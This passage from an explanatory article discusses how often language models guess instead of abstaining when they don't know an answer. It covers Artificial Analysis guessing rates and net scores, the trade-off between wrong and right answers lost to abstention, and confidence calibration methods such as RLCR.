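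The comparison is less exact because each company defines its own effort settings. "High" is Argon's top setting (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026), so both Argon and Astra ran at their highest settings. The labels are also a poor guide to how much text a model produces. On a broader set of tasks, Argon used an average of 62,000 output tokens at high effort, and GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, used 27,000 at maximum effort.

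Developers publish few details of how they train these models, but all of them presumably began with next-token prediction. If so, that objective doesn't determine how often the finished assistant guesses, because one model trained on it guesses on 4% of the questions it can't answer and another guesses on 59%. The comparison can't show that scoring causes the difference, because the models also differ in size, training data and post-training, any of which could matter.

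Comparing models from one company removes some of these differences. OpenAI's rate at maximum effort fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that accuracy didn't suffer. (The later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't necessarily mean that guessing increased, because Artificial Analysis had by then removed the questions that had become too easy.)

A low rate doesn't mean a model knows much. In September 2026 the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The rate also doesn't measure how many questions a model gets right. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and has a rate of 59%, while another answers 20% correctly and has a rate of 30%. Both give wrong answers to about 24% of all questions, but 72% of the first model's answers are right, compared with 45% of the second's.

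Artificial Analysis therefore also reports a net score, which adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and gives zero for declining to answer. When the test appeared in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on the harder version. Knowing more and guessing less both raise this score, so the improvement doesn't measure abstention alone.

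The test is also now part of a prominent ranking, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues recommended. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists it among the nine tests in the company's Intelligence Index. Its influence there is limited, since a developer can still make up for frequent guessing with good results on the other tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came second in the Index despite its rate of 59%.

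### What it costs to abstain

Changing how tests are scored doesn't change what users want. Someone planning a holiday may prefer an itinerary with one wrong opening time to no itinerary, and WildBench's grading instructions may reflect that preference accurately. If people who rate answers for RLHF also dislike refusals, training will reward guesses even if every public test penalises them. Users rarely state how sure they want an assistant to be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so outside a test the assistant has to infer from the request how much a mistake would matter.

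Fewer wrong answers also usually mean fewer right ones. Per 100 questions, the consistency check removed about 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones for Gemini 3 Pro, and 30 wrong and 7 right for GPT-5. The check is worthwhile for Gemini 3 Pro if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and for GPT-5 if it does more than about a quarter as much. A medical service would accept either trade-off, but someone looking for ideas to verify might not.

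The exchange improves as the model gets better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA test, the RLCR model gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward did so 50% of the time, no better than chance. Even with RLCR, any confidence threshold that removed most of the wrong answers would also remove many right ones. Guo and Li's memory limit implies that some of this confusion will remain in any model that can't store all the facts, whatever reward its developers use.

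A penalty is least useful against popular myths, because a model may repeat them consistently and with high confidence. Such an answer will pass the consistency check, and even a 9-point penalty won't make the model decline to answer if its confidence is above 90%. RLCR could lower that confidence, but only if the graded questions include myths, or something similar enough for the model to learn when a common claim is likely to be false.
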